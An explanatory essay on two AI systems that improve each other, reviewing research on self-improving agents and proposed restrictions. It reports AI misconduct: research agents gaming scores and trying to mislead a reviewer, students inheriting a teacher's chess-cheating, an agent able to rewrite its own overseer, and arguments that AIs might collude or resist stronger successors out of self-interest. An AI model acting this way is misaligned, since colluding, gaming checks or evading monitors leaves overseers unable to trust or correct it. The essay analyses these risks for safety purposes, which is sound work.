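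However, more accurate models also tend to make more similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, against 33% for random guessing. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did pairs of accurate models from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend, and also finds that AI judges give higher scores to models that resemble them. If the trend continues, A and B will make fewer mistakes as they improve, but will share a larger proportion of those that remain.

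Models' errors overlap in forecasting as well as on exam questions. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts from GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, compared with the usual 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. None of these studies had models review changes to each other, so the correlation for the pair could be higher or lower. But all of them are evidence against treating a second AI as a fully independent reviewer.

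Even if A and B start with different faults, editing each other can make them more alike. The clearest evidence comes from experiments on "subliminal learning", which Alex Cloud and colleagues first reported in 2025. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) repeated and extended them. The researchers instructed a model, the teacher, to love a particular animal, and then had it continue sequences of numbers. They kept only the answers that consisted entirely of correctly formatted numbers, and trained a student on 10,000 of them. The student started as a copy of the teacher's model, without the instruction. A control student learned from numbers that the same model had produced without any such instruction. They then asked both students for their favourite animal.

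For some animals, the student acquired the teacher's preference from the numbers alone. The effect was stronger for politicians. After training on data from a teacher instructed to favour Donald Trump, a student based on the Qwen model named Trump in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for the control. When van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell a teacher's numbers from the control numbers, it did hardly better than chance, so a partner that relied on a similar check would have approved the data.

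The effect was almost absent in Ministral, one of the three models, and it sometimes reversed in Qwen. Qwen students became less likely to name elephants, dogs or tigers after training on numbers from teachers that favored those animals.

Harmful traits can spread in the same way as a preference for a favourite animal. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) altered a teacher's internal activity so that it tried to cheat in every game against a chess engine, for example by overwriting the position on the board. They then trained students on the teacher's number sequences and on the probabilities it had given to each possible next token. The students tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. In another experiment, a teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. A student trained only on numbers did this for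 23.5% of such prompts, and never for prompts with men's names. A hidden rule like this could go undetected in many tests because it affects only certain prompts.

Cloud and colleagues found that traits passed through numbers only when teacher and student came from the same base model, the general model from which developers make specialized versions. According to Dubiński and colleagues, for example, a love of owls did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. That would give operators a simple defence, but later experiments have found exceptions. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, varied what small models had in common, and counted the training runs in which a student's preference for the teacher's animal was higher than in any control:

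| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median gain in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and order of data | 19% | 0.8 points |

Two models can therefore share a base to different degrees. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports a similar gap between larger models. After training on a million number sequences from a Qwen model with a preference for cats, a Qwen student named cats in 57–80% of its answers, while a Llama student did so in only a few percent. According to *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), this is probably because part of the signal is specific to the model that produced it.

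Using different base models gives less protection when the student learns from the teacher's probabilities instead of its finished text. Tang and colleagues had students write ordinary text while the teacher supplied its probabilities for each next token. Pairs built from the same model no longer had a consistent advantage in passing on preferences, and a preference for bears passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs built from different models.

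In the paired design, A may train B on anything, including data A wrote and A's own probabilities, so it could pass on a fault it has not detected. The risk is greatest when A and B start as copies of one model. Starting with different models does not guarantee that they stay different, because A can replace B's program and weights with ones it designed. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) warns that developers may reinforce an evaluator's blind spots if they revise it using results it selected earlier. The pair has a similar loop, since B approves a new version of A, which then revises B.

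### Would the partner have a reason to refuse?

In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, the law professor Peter Salib suggests that an AI has the same reason to fear a more capable AI as people have. The stronger system may have different goals and be better at achieving them. In Salib's example, an AI that makes paper clips builds a stronger AI to collect steel, and the new system takes apart the hardware that the first one runs on.

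Giving both systems the same goal may not help. If each gets credit only for the paper clips it makes, they are competitors. They could instead be scored on their combined output, but training often produces goals that only roughly match the one being trained for. Natural selection, for example, favoured people who had surviving offspring, yet people came to want food and sex for their own sake. An AI also couldn't just copy its real goals into its successor, because it would first have to find them in its own weights. Salib therefore expects a capable AI to stop improving until it has solved this problem.

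That prediction depends on AI systems understanding the danger before they can improve themselves. Salib noted that GPT-4 could already explain the argument for this danger and apply it to AIs. But models at least as capable now write most of the code at Anthropic, so understanding the argument has not been enough to stop them from helping to develop AI. Perhaps they don't yet have lasting goals of their own to protect, and so lack this reason to refuse.

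When Salib posted a shorter version of the argument on a forum, several commenters replied that many improvements don't require a new agent. An AI could get faster processors, learn more about the world, or train narrow tools to act as its "fingers". It could also make copies of itself that expire after a short task, or change itself in small steps and keep backups. People already improve themselves with medication and practice, usually without disaster.

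Salib agreed that some improvements carry less risk, but thought they were also less likely to transform what an AI can do. Backups may not help much, because a version whose goals had changed would not want to go back to the earlier version.

The commenters' replies are persuasive for an AI that improves itself, but much less so for the pair. An AI that adds a faster processor to its own machine probably stays the same agent with the same goals. But if B adds one to A's machine, B strengthens a possible rival, because A's goals may already differ from B's even if the upgrade doesn't change them. Salib's argument therefore gives B more reason to be cautious than an AI improving itself would have.

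However, B would be protecting itself, not people. If a change made A better at deceiving its operators but no more dangerous to B, B would have no selfish reason to object. B might also block an upgrade that people badly wanted. And under the original permissions, a B that fears A can do better by rewriting A's goals to match its own than by refusing to upgrade A. A has the same reason to rewrite B's goals first.

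If every edit needs both systems' consent, neither can make one alone, so they have to bargain. A can offer to approve B's upgrade if B approves A's, and if both gain equally, neither falls behind. Salib points out that AIs may reach such agreements more easily than people, because they can show each other their code, and exact copies can predict each other's actions. Salib hoped that AIs would use this ability to hold back from dangerous improvements together. But A and B could just as easily agree to approve everything the other wants. Auditors call this collusion, and it also defeats separation of duties in companies.

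If both systems have the same goal, they have less reason to fear each other, but the partner also loses its selfish reason to refuse dangerous changes. Giving them different goals preserves that reason but adds a motive for conflict. The most useful partner would refuse changes because they might harm people. But if developers knew how to build such a partner, they could build A the same way and would have much less need for a check.

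### Fresh systems and vetoes

*AI Safety Ideas Babble*, an informal list of 25 ideas, includes two arrangements that might give an AI better reasons to be careful. In one, developers apply an AI's proposed updates only to a fresh AI, which they have trained from a different random start. The first AI can't know whether the new one will share its inner goals, so it should propose only updates that it would be willing to give to an AI with different goals.

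This addresses some of the pair's weaknesses. A has less to gain from a hidden flaw if it can't tell who will benefit, and Tang and colleagues' results suggest that a different starting point usually weakens the transfer of traits. But training a new AI for each update would be very expensive. The plan also fails if the proposer can hide its own goals in the update, because it then knows something about the stranger. The list's author doubts that anyone could rule out such workarounds.

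The other arrangement uses several AIs with competing goals. Any of them can veto an upgrade beforehand, and if none does, they all receive it at the same moment. An AI that wants to use an upgrade to grab resources takes a risk, because a rival might get them first and leave it powerless. The vetoes stop an AI from proposing upgrades that mainly benefit itself and its allies. They also make upgrades require consent, which the original permissions do not.

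Giving more AIs a veto makes the check stronger if their mistakes are unrelated. If each AI misses 10% of harmful upgrades, two will both miss 1%, and five will all miss one in 100,000. But each AI will also reject some good upgrades. If each rejects 20% of them, two AIs will let through 64% of the good upgrades, and five will let through 33%. Shared blind spots reduce the protection against harmful upgrades, sometimes drastically. Competing AIs also have no reason to veto an upgrade that helps all of them at people's expense.

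The author thinks this scheme has an advantage over other ideas for controlling upgrades, because no AI has an incentive to plant a workaround on purpose. But an upgrade might create one by accident, and then every AI would have a reason to exploit it before the others did. Simultaneous upgrades keep the rivals evenly matched, but they can also be much faster than taking turns, which leaves people less time to notice a problem.

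## What do experiments with AI systems that improve AI systems show?

Nobody appears to have built the paired design, but since 2025 researchers have run many experiments in which AI systems improve AI systems. In some, an agent rewrites its own scaffold. In others, one system trains another without being trained in return, or two models train each other. The last kind is closest to the paired design, but some of the best evidence on whether an improvement loop matters comes from agents that rewrite their own scaffolds.

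### Agents that rewrite their own scaffolds

Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025), in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, started with an agent that could open files, overwrite them and run commands. It ran mostly on the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose weights stayed frozen, but it could edit its whole codebase, including its prompts and tools. In each round, the researchers tested the current agent on a fixed set of programming tasks. The best agent so far then looked through the records of all earlier versions, chose an improvement, and wrote it into a new version. The best agent was the one with the highest value of

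U = 0.5 × score + 0.25 × (1 − cost/$10) + 0.25 × (1 − time/300 seconds),

where the score runs from 0 to 1, and cost and time are per problem. An agent that solves 40% of its problems, at $2 and 120 seconds each, gets 0.55. It could reach 0.60 by solving half of the problems, or by solving the same 40% twice as fast.

The main test was a sample of 50 tasks from SWE-bench, in which an agent must repair software based on a real bug report. Over 15 rounds, at a cost of about $7,000, the score rose from 17% to 51%. The agent wrote itself better editing tools and, in round 9, a tool for finding where a program defines a name. Progress was uneven, with scores of 44%, 27% and 53% in rounds 12 to 14. With only 50 tasks, the standard error of a score near 50% is about 7 points, so chance could explain small changes between rounds but not the overall rise. Robeyns and colleagues concede that much of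 the early gain came from faster and cheaper editing, because the agent had only five minutes per problem.

The agent hardly improved at difficult maths and science questions. It passed many of these to another model, o3-mini, which scored 87% and 79% on the two tests by itself, but the whole system averaged only 76%. Robeyns and colleagues suspect that some of the reasoning aids the agent added interrupted a model that already reasoned well. This fits the argument that frozen weights limit what a better scaffold can achieve, although one short run can't show where that limit is.

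Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) ran a similar process for 80 rounds in *Darwin Gödel Machine*. A Gödel machine is a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. Zhang and colleagues replaced the proof with tests. Their agents could change their own code, but not the weights of the underlying model, the tests, or the program that chose which agent to modify next. That program kept every agent that could still edit code, and could pick any of them to modify later.

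| Model and test | Original agent | Best evolved agent |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet on SWE-bench, as in the search | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| o3-mini on SWE-bench | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet on SWE-bench | 19.0% | 59.5% |

The second and third rows show that a scaffold evolved around one model can help other models too. So in a pair, A could pass a useful tool to B even if they ran on different models.

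The best agent's line of descent included two versions that scored worse than their parents. A partner that rejected every drop in score would have blocked that line. Zhang and colleagues also tried keeping only the latest working version, but a bad change then made later improvements harder.

Their most relevant comparison for the paired design is a run in which the original agent made every modification but never received one, just as B upgrades A while B never changes. The agents it produced improved at first, but the gains soon tapered off. The growth model predicted steady gains in this case. The experiment may have fallen short because the unchanged agent ran out of improvements it could find. The full system improved more, which supports the claim that it matters whether improvements reach the improver. But it doesn't show runaway improvement. A score that cannot exceed 100% is a poor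 measure of acceleration, and 80 rounds took about two weeks.

These scores are also well below those of current models. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, models went from low single digits to nearly the maximum score on SWE-bench in two years. New models therefore raised scores on this test more than either agent's changes to its scaffold did. The paired design allows each system to change the other's weights, which neither experiment tried.

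Both experiments are closer to the paired design than the word "self-improving" suggests. Each agent wrote a new version and the old one stayed in an archive, so a rule against changing one's own running code would have allowed the process. The main difference from the paired design is that no new agent rewrote the agent that made it.

### Who supervised the agents?

Both teams kept records of every version. Zhang and colleagues ran their agents in isolated sandboxes with strict time limits and monitored the code changes. They found no evidence of harmful behaviour.

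Robeyns and colleagues gave people a web interface for following the agent's actions and added a second AI as an overseer. By default, the overseer read a record of the agent's activity every 30 seconds, and it could message the agent or, in serious cases, stop it. The overseer could run on a different model from the agent, so it resembled the partner in the paired design. It also had the partner's main weakness, because the overseer's code was in the codebase the agent could rewrite. Robeyns and colleagues thought that if the system also changed its weights, the risks would be higher and watching its activity would be inadequate.

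Zhang and colleagues did not let the agents modify the program that selected among them. They suggest that future systems include a part that no agent can modify and that can evaluate and halt the rest. No part of the original pair is protected from modification in this way.

Newer projects let more parts of the system change. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, surveyed 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026. They describe Escher-Loop, in which optimizer agents improve both task-solving agents and themselves while the benchmark changes. The Red Queen Gödel Machine improves its evaluators along with its agents. But most projects still change one part of a scaffold inside a sandbox and check the result against a fixed test.

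An agent's additions to its own scaffold do not always help. Chen, Wang and Qu cite SkillsBench, a test of written procedures that agents can load while they work. Procedures written by people raised success rates by 16.2 percentage points, while those written by language models made no measurable difference. Other researchers are now trying to make model-written procedures as useful as human-written ones by having models test and revise them.

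### One system improves another

In Anthropic's August 2026 study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 look for ways to train bad behaviour out of small open models. They chose ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception, giving in to a user's mistaken belief, and following harmful requests, and picked a model with roughly two to seven billion parameters for each.

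Five agents worked on each problem in parallel. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, and described it in a short paper before seeing any results. A monitor checked the code, and the agent then trained the small model for about half an hour on one processor. A separate program scored the trained model and posted the result where all five agents could see it. The agents repeated this for up to 48 hours.

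For each safety test, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

(new score − original score) ÷ (perfect score − original score).

The agents tried to maximize the geometric mean of these shares. A method that closed 80% of the gap on two tests but only 10% on a third scored (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.1)^(1/3) = 40%, while the ordinary average would be 57%. A method that made no progress on even one test scored zero. This made it harder for an agent to score well by exploiting a single test.

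The first version of the study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, reports the best result for each problem. The agents closed 96% of the gap for reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success instead of doing what the user wants), 82% for deception, but only 26% for giving in to users' mistaken beliefs. For all ten problems, the leading method also beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen. The methods the researchers selected worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

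The researchers also collected ideas from 28 people with experience in AI safety. The agents overtook the best human idea after an average of 6.4 hours. Chen, Wen and Kirchner don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the people couldn't revise their ideas, while the agents' best method came from roughly 150 attempts.

None of the improved models went on to improve the agents, and a two-billion-parameter model probably couldn't have. The agents were improving the models' behaviour, not their ability to do research. They had to avoid damaging the models' general abilities but had no reason to increase them. The study therefore shows that one AI can usefully change another, but gives little evidence about whether the changes would build on each other in a loop.

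A smaller experiment in the same study comes closer to what A and B would have to do. Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which scored slightly higher than Sonnet on an index of general capability (158 to 156). Sonnet could only write training data, not change the training method. In about 60 hours, it tried more than 50 solutions, and the best closed 65% of the safety gap with about 2,400 examples. The released version of Opus, after Anthropic's full training, closed 72%. So an AI can improve the behaviour of a system at least as capable as itself, if it has good tests. But the early version of Opus had already received some safety training, and it did not change Sonnet in return.

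The monitor that approved the agents' code also ran on Claude Opus 4.8, so this tested one copy of a model checking another. After the runs, another monitor searched the agents' reasoning for signs of cheating. Claude Opus 4.8 then reviewed each suspicious case in full and confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to get a higher score by chance. "It's just a lottery on a fixed-quality model", one reasoned. In ten cases, agents imitated the format of a test in their training data, and in eight they tried to mislead the reviewer; some attempts did more than one of these. None of the cheating produced a method that the researchers reported as their best. That is encouraging, but the count leaves out any cheating that the monitor missed, and the agents were not trying hard to hide their cheating.

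Earlier experiments also had AI systems improve other AI systems. In April 2026, Anthropic described nine agents that looked for ways to train a strong model under a weaker one's supervision. They recovered 97% of the performance lost by not training on correct answers, in 800 combined hours and at a cost of about $18,000. Two human researchers had recovered 23% in about a week. The agents' result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an agent that reduced similar safety failures with little human help.

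The survey by Chen, Wang and Qu also covers a longer run, A-Evolve-Training, in which an AI system managed the later training of a 30-billion-parameter model for several weeks. It chose the data and training recipe, read the results, and decided what to keep, all without human involvement. After four rounds, the model scored 0.86 on a public leaderboard, compared with 0.87 for the best human entry. Partway through, the system found that its internal test score was rising while the outside score stayed flat, so it began to count unusually high internal scores against a candidate. A partner in the paired design would also need to recognize when a test has stopped being useful, but this system had an outside score for comparison.

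### Models that train each other

In the experiments closest to the paired design, one model sets questions for another. R-Zero, which Huang and colleagues introduced in 2025, starts with two copies of the same model, a Challenger and a Solver, and uses no questions or answers supplied by people. The Challenger earns rewards for questions at the edge of what the Solver can do, and the Solver then trains on those questions. As the Solver improves, the Challenger has to find harder ones.

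The Solver trains on its most common answer to each question as if it were correct. As the questions get harder, more of these answers are wrong, so the Solver trains on more of its own mistakes.

*Dr. Zero* (2026) uses the same arrangement for agents that answer questions by searching for information. Training alternates between the model that sets questions and the model that answers them. As the answering model improves, easy questions earn the question-setter less reward, so it moves to questions that need more steps. Neither model needs human-written examples, but both depend on an outside search system for facts.

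These models form a loop, because each one's progress changes what the other learns. But neither edits the other, since a fixed training program written by people adjusts both sets of weights. The Challenger cannot redesign the Solver or give it a better way to learn, whereas A could do both to B. The models also get better at setting and solving problems, which is different from getting better at building AI systems. In the growth model, each improvement to A makes A better at improving B, but that link is weak in these experiments.

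Does the loop help at all? Deng, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Direct Self-Evolving Optimization*, tested what happens without training the question-setter. They used a frozen model to write questions and vary them, and had the current solver score each one. A selection rule then favoured the most useful questions. In the idealized version, the probability of choosing question x is proportional to

p₀(x) × e^(s(x)/λ),

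where p₀(x) is how likely the frozen model is to write the question, s(x) is how useful it is to the current solver, and λ sets how selective the process is. If λ is 1, a question that scores two points higher than another becomes about 7.4 times as likely, relative to that other question, as it was before.

The solver reasoned about as well as one trained with R-Zero, in less than half the time. Using a different frozen model, available only through an online service, improved the solver further. In this setting, choosing questions well was about as good as training a partner to write them. In the Darwin Gödel Machine experiment, by contrast, an unchanging improver soon fell behind, probably because its job was harder. A fixed model can write many questions, and the solver's results show which ones are useful, but an agent that rewrites software has to invent each improvement itself. The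 paired design gives its systems this harder job, so its loop probably matters more than R-Zero's.

*Multiagent Finetuning* (Subramaniam, Du and colleagues, 2025) offers some evidence that several models can keep improving for longer than one. Copies of a model debate the answers to problems, and each copy then trains on different parts of the debates. Some learn to propose answers and others to criticize them. The group improved over more rounds than a single model trained on its own output, which soon levelled off. The researchers attribute this to the variety among the copies, which kept them from all learning the same way of reasoning. This suggests that a second system could remove an obstacle to improvement as well as act as a check. But here too, the models only produced training data for a fixed procedure.

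Chen, Wang and Qu cite two studies of how this kind of training can fail. Pu and colleagues found that models that set their own problems tend to collapse unless something filters their training data and ties their rewards to reality. Dineen and colleagues found that question-setters settle on a narrow range of problems that earn rewards, leaving the solver with little new to learn. Castanyer and colleagues tried to prevent this by having separate groups of models evaluate each other.

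A single model can also collapse, so having a partner is not the cause. When Lin repeatedly trained one model on programming problems with reliable tests, its success rate rose and then fell, sometimes almost to zero. Collapse may stop a pair from becoming more capable, but it would be a poor safety measure because anyone who wanted the pair to be useful would try to fix it.

### How common are fully closed loops?

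Chen, Wang and Qu call a loop closed if a system creates, tests and applies its own improvements without human review. Nearly all of the 1,250 papers they reviewed describe less autonomous systems, in which an automatic test guides the improvements but people check the results and decide what to use. Closed loops that also rewrite their own standard of improvement are the rarest. The paired design belongs in this group because A can rewrite the part of B that judges A.

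The survey doesn't show how common closed loops are inside AI companies, which publish only some of their work. Its sample also favours recent and popular topics. About 74% of the papers came out in 2026, so most of their results are too new to have proved reliable.

According to Chen, Wang and Qu, the main limit is the difficulty of telling whether a change is an improvement. The most reliable check is a program that verifies mathematical proofs, followed by tests that run code, then AI judges, and finally a model's confidence in its own work. Systems with stronger checks have generally improved more. *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) similarly reports that more than two thirds of the self-improving systems it surveyed used a target that a machine could check. Across 22 subject areas, whether such a target existed mattered more than how good models already were at the subject.

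In an experiment by DeVilling, which the survey also covers, models from three companies criticized and revised their own work for ten rounds without an outside check. The amount of new information in each revision fell by 55%, and the models mostly reworded what they already had. A single outside check in the third round was enough to get them to add new information again.

A second model may not count as an outside check. Tan and colleagues found that models that reward themselves are especially likely to reinforce mistakes they are confident about. If A and B are copies of one model, B will probably share many of those mistakes. The survey cites a related theoretical result by Zenil, that a self-training system degrades if the share of information from outside falls towards zero. Nobody knows how much outside information is enough to prevent this.

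A pair that could only exchange opinions would therefore probably stall. But A and B can run programs, which gives them an outside check on speed and accuracy but not on each other's goals, so their abilities could keep improving while their goals went largely unchecked. The August 2026 study shows that researchers can measure some kinds of bad behaviour, but its agents could work only on problems for which someone had already written a test.

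### Each generation helps build the next

AI companies already use their models to help develop later ones. Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of Anthropic's new code before February 2025 and more than 80% by May 2026. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical engineer there added eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, since more code isn't necessarily better code. In its March 2026 survey of 130 research staff, the median estimate was that AI made them about four times as productive, though the company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

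Claude performs best when someone else sets the goal. Anthropic asks each new model to speed up a program that trains a small AI. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the program about three times as fast on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. The starting program left a lot of room for improvement, so Anthropic can't necessarily speed up the training of its real models by as much.

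Choosing what to do next is harder for AI systems. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour and had Claude models suggest a next step. Another copy of Claude, given the outcome of the work, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's choice in 64% of cases. In a separate set of 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, it rated the models' suggestions better only about 20% of the time. People at Anthropic still decide which problems to work on and which results to trust.

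Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark expects people may eventually drop out of this process. Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* quotes the company's prediction that each version of Claude "could be built by the version before it". A ban on self-modification would not prevent this, because each version would build a successor instead of modifying itself, as in the chain where every system builds another that is 10% better.

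The process already includes something like the partner's check, because a copy of Claude reviews every proposed change to Anthropic's code. When Anthropic ran this reviewer on past changes, it found that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier failures of its website, claude.ai. The engineers who wrote the code had missed those bugs, so the extra check was useful, but it would still have missed the other two thirds.

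## Which further restrictions would break the loop?

The ban on self-editing still lets A change B and B change A. To break the improvement loop, a rule has to stop at least one of these or let somebody outside the pair stop it. The table compares four candidate rules.

| Restriction | A changes B | B changes A | A or B builds a new AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-way improvement | no | yes | not covered |
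| Human approval | if a person agrees | if a person agrees | depends on the wording |
| Waiting period | after a delay | after a delay | after a delay |
| Ban on building or improving AI | no | no | no |

### One-way improvement

The smallest change to the design is to let B improve A but not let A improve B, so B stays as its developers built it. In the growth model, A then reaches only level 6 after 50 rounds, instead of level 117. The change also removes B's worst weakness as a check on A, because A can no longer rewrite its own reviewer. The developers can spend months testing B, knowing that A won't change it afterwards.

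The drawback is that B never gets better at its job. In the Darwin Gödel Machine experiment, an improver that never changed soon produced little further improvement. One-way improvement works best when the improver is much more capable than the system it works on, as in Anthropic's August 2026 study, where strong agents corrected the behaviour of small models.

A rule that lets B improve A but bars A from modifying B would probably fail because people would replace B with a copy of A once A was clearly better. If developers did this every ten rounds and A doubled its level between swaps, A would rise from level 1 to 32 after 50 rounds and 1,024 after 100. Growth would again be exponential, even though A had never modified B. The rule therefore has to cover what people do with A as well as what A does.

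### A person in every training cycle

An undated forum post, *Dangers of Closed-Loop AI*, argues for human involvement using control theory, the study of how to regulate machines and processes. A closed-loop system uses its results as input, while an open-loop system carries out its plan without using them. An open-loop paper clip machine can't respond when it makes too few clips, so a person has to improve it, and that person can also decide whether the improvement is a good idea. The post compares this to nuclear weapons, where automatic retaliation could be much more dangerous than leaving the final decision to a person.

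The author would restrict AI that can change its behaviour without a training process that includes a human. The restriction would probably be a moratorium on autonomous systems with no human in the loop, especially AIs used to improve themselves or to "train other AIs". Restricting the training of other AIs would cover much of what A and B do to each other. The author guesses that the moratorium might make us 20% safer, but gives no calculation.

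One of the problems the post lists with the proposal is that anyone can make a closed-loop system by combining two or more open-loop ones, which is almost a description of the paired design. An inspector who looked at A or B alone would find a system that needs something else to improve it. The rule works only if the inspector treats the two as one system.

Another problem is that a system can be open-loop in one respect and closed-loop in another. A model with frozen weights can still change its behaviour through its memory, so a person who supervised every training cycle would miss whatever A learned between cycles. People might also mistake a closed-loop system for an open-loop one until it was too late to control it. Finally, people will keep improving open-loop AIs, and these could become dangerous even with a human involved.

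One commenter pointed out that factories have used closed-loop control with neural networks since the mid-1990s, and that self-driving cars and advanced heating systems also depend on feedback. A broad moratorium could ban all of these systems. Engineers already limit how far and how fast such a controller may adjust a machine. Operators could limit the pair in the same way, for instance by capping how much of A's code B may replace in a day.

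Another commenter objected that the proposal achieves safety by crippling what AI can do. The author agreed, and replied that most policy proposals for AI safety do the same.

Requiring human approval would slow the pair a lot. If it makes both directions of improvement a hundred times slower in the growth model, the pair doubles every 693 units of time instead of every 7. But growth remains exponential as long as people keep approving the improvements.

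In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), the AI researcher Vincent Conitzer worries that people asked whether a more capable AI is safe would defer to the AI arguing that it is. He compares them to a judge who must decide on bail after an opaque AI system has labelled the defendant "high-risk". If experienced judges tend to defer to a fairly simple system in a familiar setting, he argues, people will find it much harder to resist a superhuman one. In the worst case, asking them would be like asking a dog whether the family should move to Japan or Turkey.

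Reviewers would also need to know what to check for. In October 2026, at an event run by the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI, Conitzer joined a working group that tried to list the conditions under which recursive self-improvement would make sense. The suggestions ranged from fixing weaknesses in computer security to making sure the AI would not take over most of the universe with space probes. Conitzer thinks the answers differed so much because people had different outcomes in mind. One reviewer might therefore approve an upgrade for the same reasons another would reject it.

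### Improving AI together with people

People could also do the research with the AI instead of approving its finished work. Weston and Foerster call this "co-improvement" in *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, a position paper from Meta in December 2025. People and AI systems would work together to choose problems, create benchmarks, design experiments and analyse failures. Developers would train and test models on research collaboration, much as they now do on coding. The people are supposed to improve too, by learning from the work.

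Weston and Foerster argue that people and AI doing research together would be faster than building AI that improves itself alone, because people and AI are good at different things. They also think it would be safer, because people could steer the research at each step, whereas an autonomous system might pursue a version of "solving AI" that ignores human needs.

Anthropic's data on research decisions partly support the first argument, because neither the researchers nor Claude always made the better choice. A person and an AI who could tell whose judgement to trust in each case would do better than either alone. This advantage lasts only while people remain better at something, and Weston and Foerster themselves expect AI to overtake people in more and more areas. Once it ends, a company in a hurry would have little commercial reason to keep its researchers involved.

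Co-improvement helps with the problem of deference, because someone who helped design an experiment is in a better position to question its result than a reviewer who sees only the final change. But it does not break the loop permanently. Weston and Foerster expect a successful project to end with a superintelligent system that can improve itself, as the approach they oppose would. They hope for more opportunity to guide the process before then.

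### A wait between generations

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. Under this rule, if A made B much stronger, B could not change A until the wait was over.

A wait sets a minimum time for each trip around the loop, though it leaves every part of the loop in place. In Forethought's example, each doubling of software efficiency comes sooner than the last. If each doubling counts as a new generation, and the developers wait 90 days before using it, the first ten doublings take almost three years instead of less than eight months. However good the systems become, efficiency can't double more than once every 90 days, so growth is at most exponential.

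People can use that time to test a model before it influences its successor, and they don't have to judge every edit. But useful advances arrive later. Unless the rule exempts repairs, the stronger B also has to wait before fixing a dangerous flaw it finds in A.

The rule also depends on what "much stronger" means. If a 10% upgrade does not count, A and B could make 25 such upgrades each without waiting and end up almost 11 times as capable. To prevent this, regulators would have to measure the total gain since the last wait. A wait also does not limit the size of a single step, so developers might save up improvements and release them all in one generation.

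David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's wider plan for regulating AI companies "regulatory capture", according to Axios. Competition is another difficulty, because a company that waits may lose its lead to one that doesn't. Conitzer reports that some people at the FAR.AI event saw recursive self-improvement as a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would be better off if nobody started it, but each company or country would rather start than hold back. Others there rejected that description.

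### Stopping AI systems from building AI

A ban on building or improving any AI would stop A and B from changing each other, and would also cover successors. Ramana Kumar, then a safety researcher at DeepMind, discussed a restriction of this kind in an interview, *The Unavoidable Problem of Self-Improvement in AI* (Creighton, 2019). He saw two obvious answers to the problem of trusting a system's changes to itself when nobody can predict them. Designers could restrict the system's ability to produce other AI agents, or allow only kinds of improvement that they considered safe, such as software updates and memory upgrades.

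Kumar rejected both answers. He did not want to make self-improvement safe by forbidding it. He wanted to build an agent that could build another, too capable for people to reason about its safety in advance, and to be able to trust the first agent to do that reasoning. He also thought the second answer would be very hard to carry out, because preventing even one specific kind of modification would require understanding self-improvement so deeply that this understanding would probably be enough to solve the whole problem.

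The first objection concerns what the restriction gives up, not whether it would work, so it need not bother someone who only wants to prevent runaway improvement. The second is more serious, because anyone enforcing a ban has to recognise what counts as building or improving an AI. As an ordinary user, Conitzer asked a model to train the largest language model it could from scratch. It carried out every step after a single prompt, and when Conitzer asked for a better model, it tried a range of improvements, apparently with some success. The resulting model was still poor, partly because little computing power was available. A limit on computing power may therefore be easier to enforce than a ban on particular requests.

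Under a complete ban, Anthropic would also lose the system that writes most of its code, and nobody could use AI agents to repair the behaviour of other models. In a video for investors from November 2026, which Willison (2026) transcribed, Anthropic said that its model Mythos had taken three days to get Claude running on a new type of chip. Similar work used to take dozens of engineers months. The company also expects Claude to discover, entirely by itself, ways to train equally good models with less computing.

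Anthropic announced a much narrower restriction in June 2026, in the technical report for its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. New safeguards would make Claude less effective when users asked for help with developing frontier language models, for example with training infrastructure or AI chip design. The safeguards would be invisible to users and would alter the user's prompt, the model's internal activity or some of its weights. Anthropic estimated that they would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

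Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, objected to a model that "silently corrupts its replies" to slow research that might conflict with its maker's goals. Anthropic walked back the policy after an outcry from researchers. Willison does not say in his update whether the company dropped the limits or replaced them.

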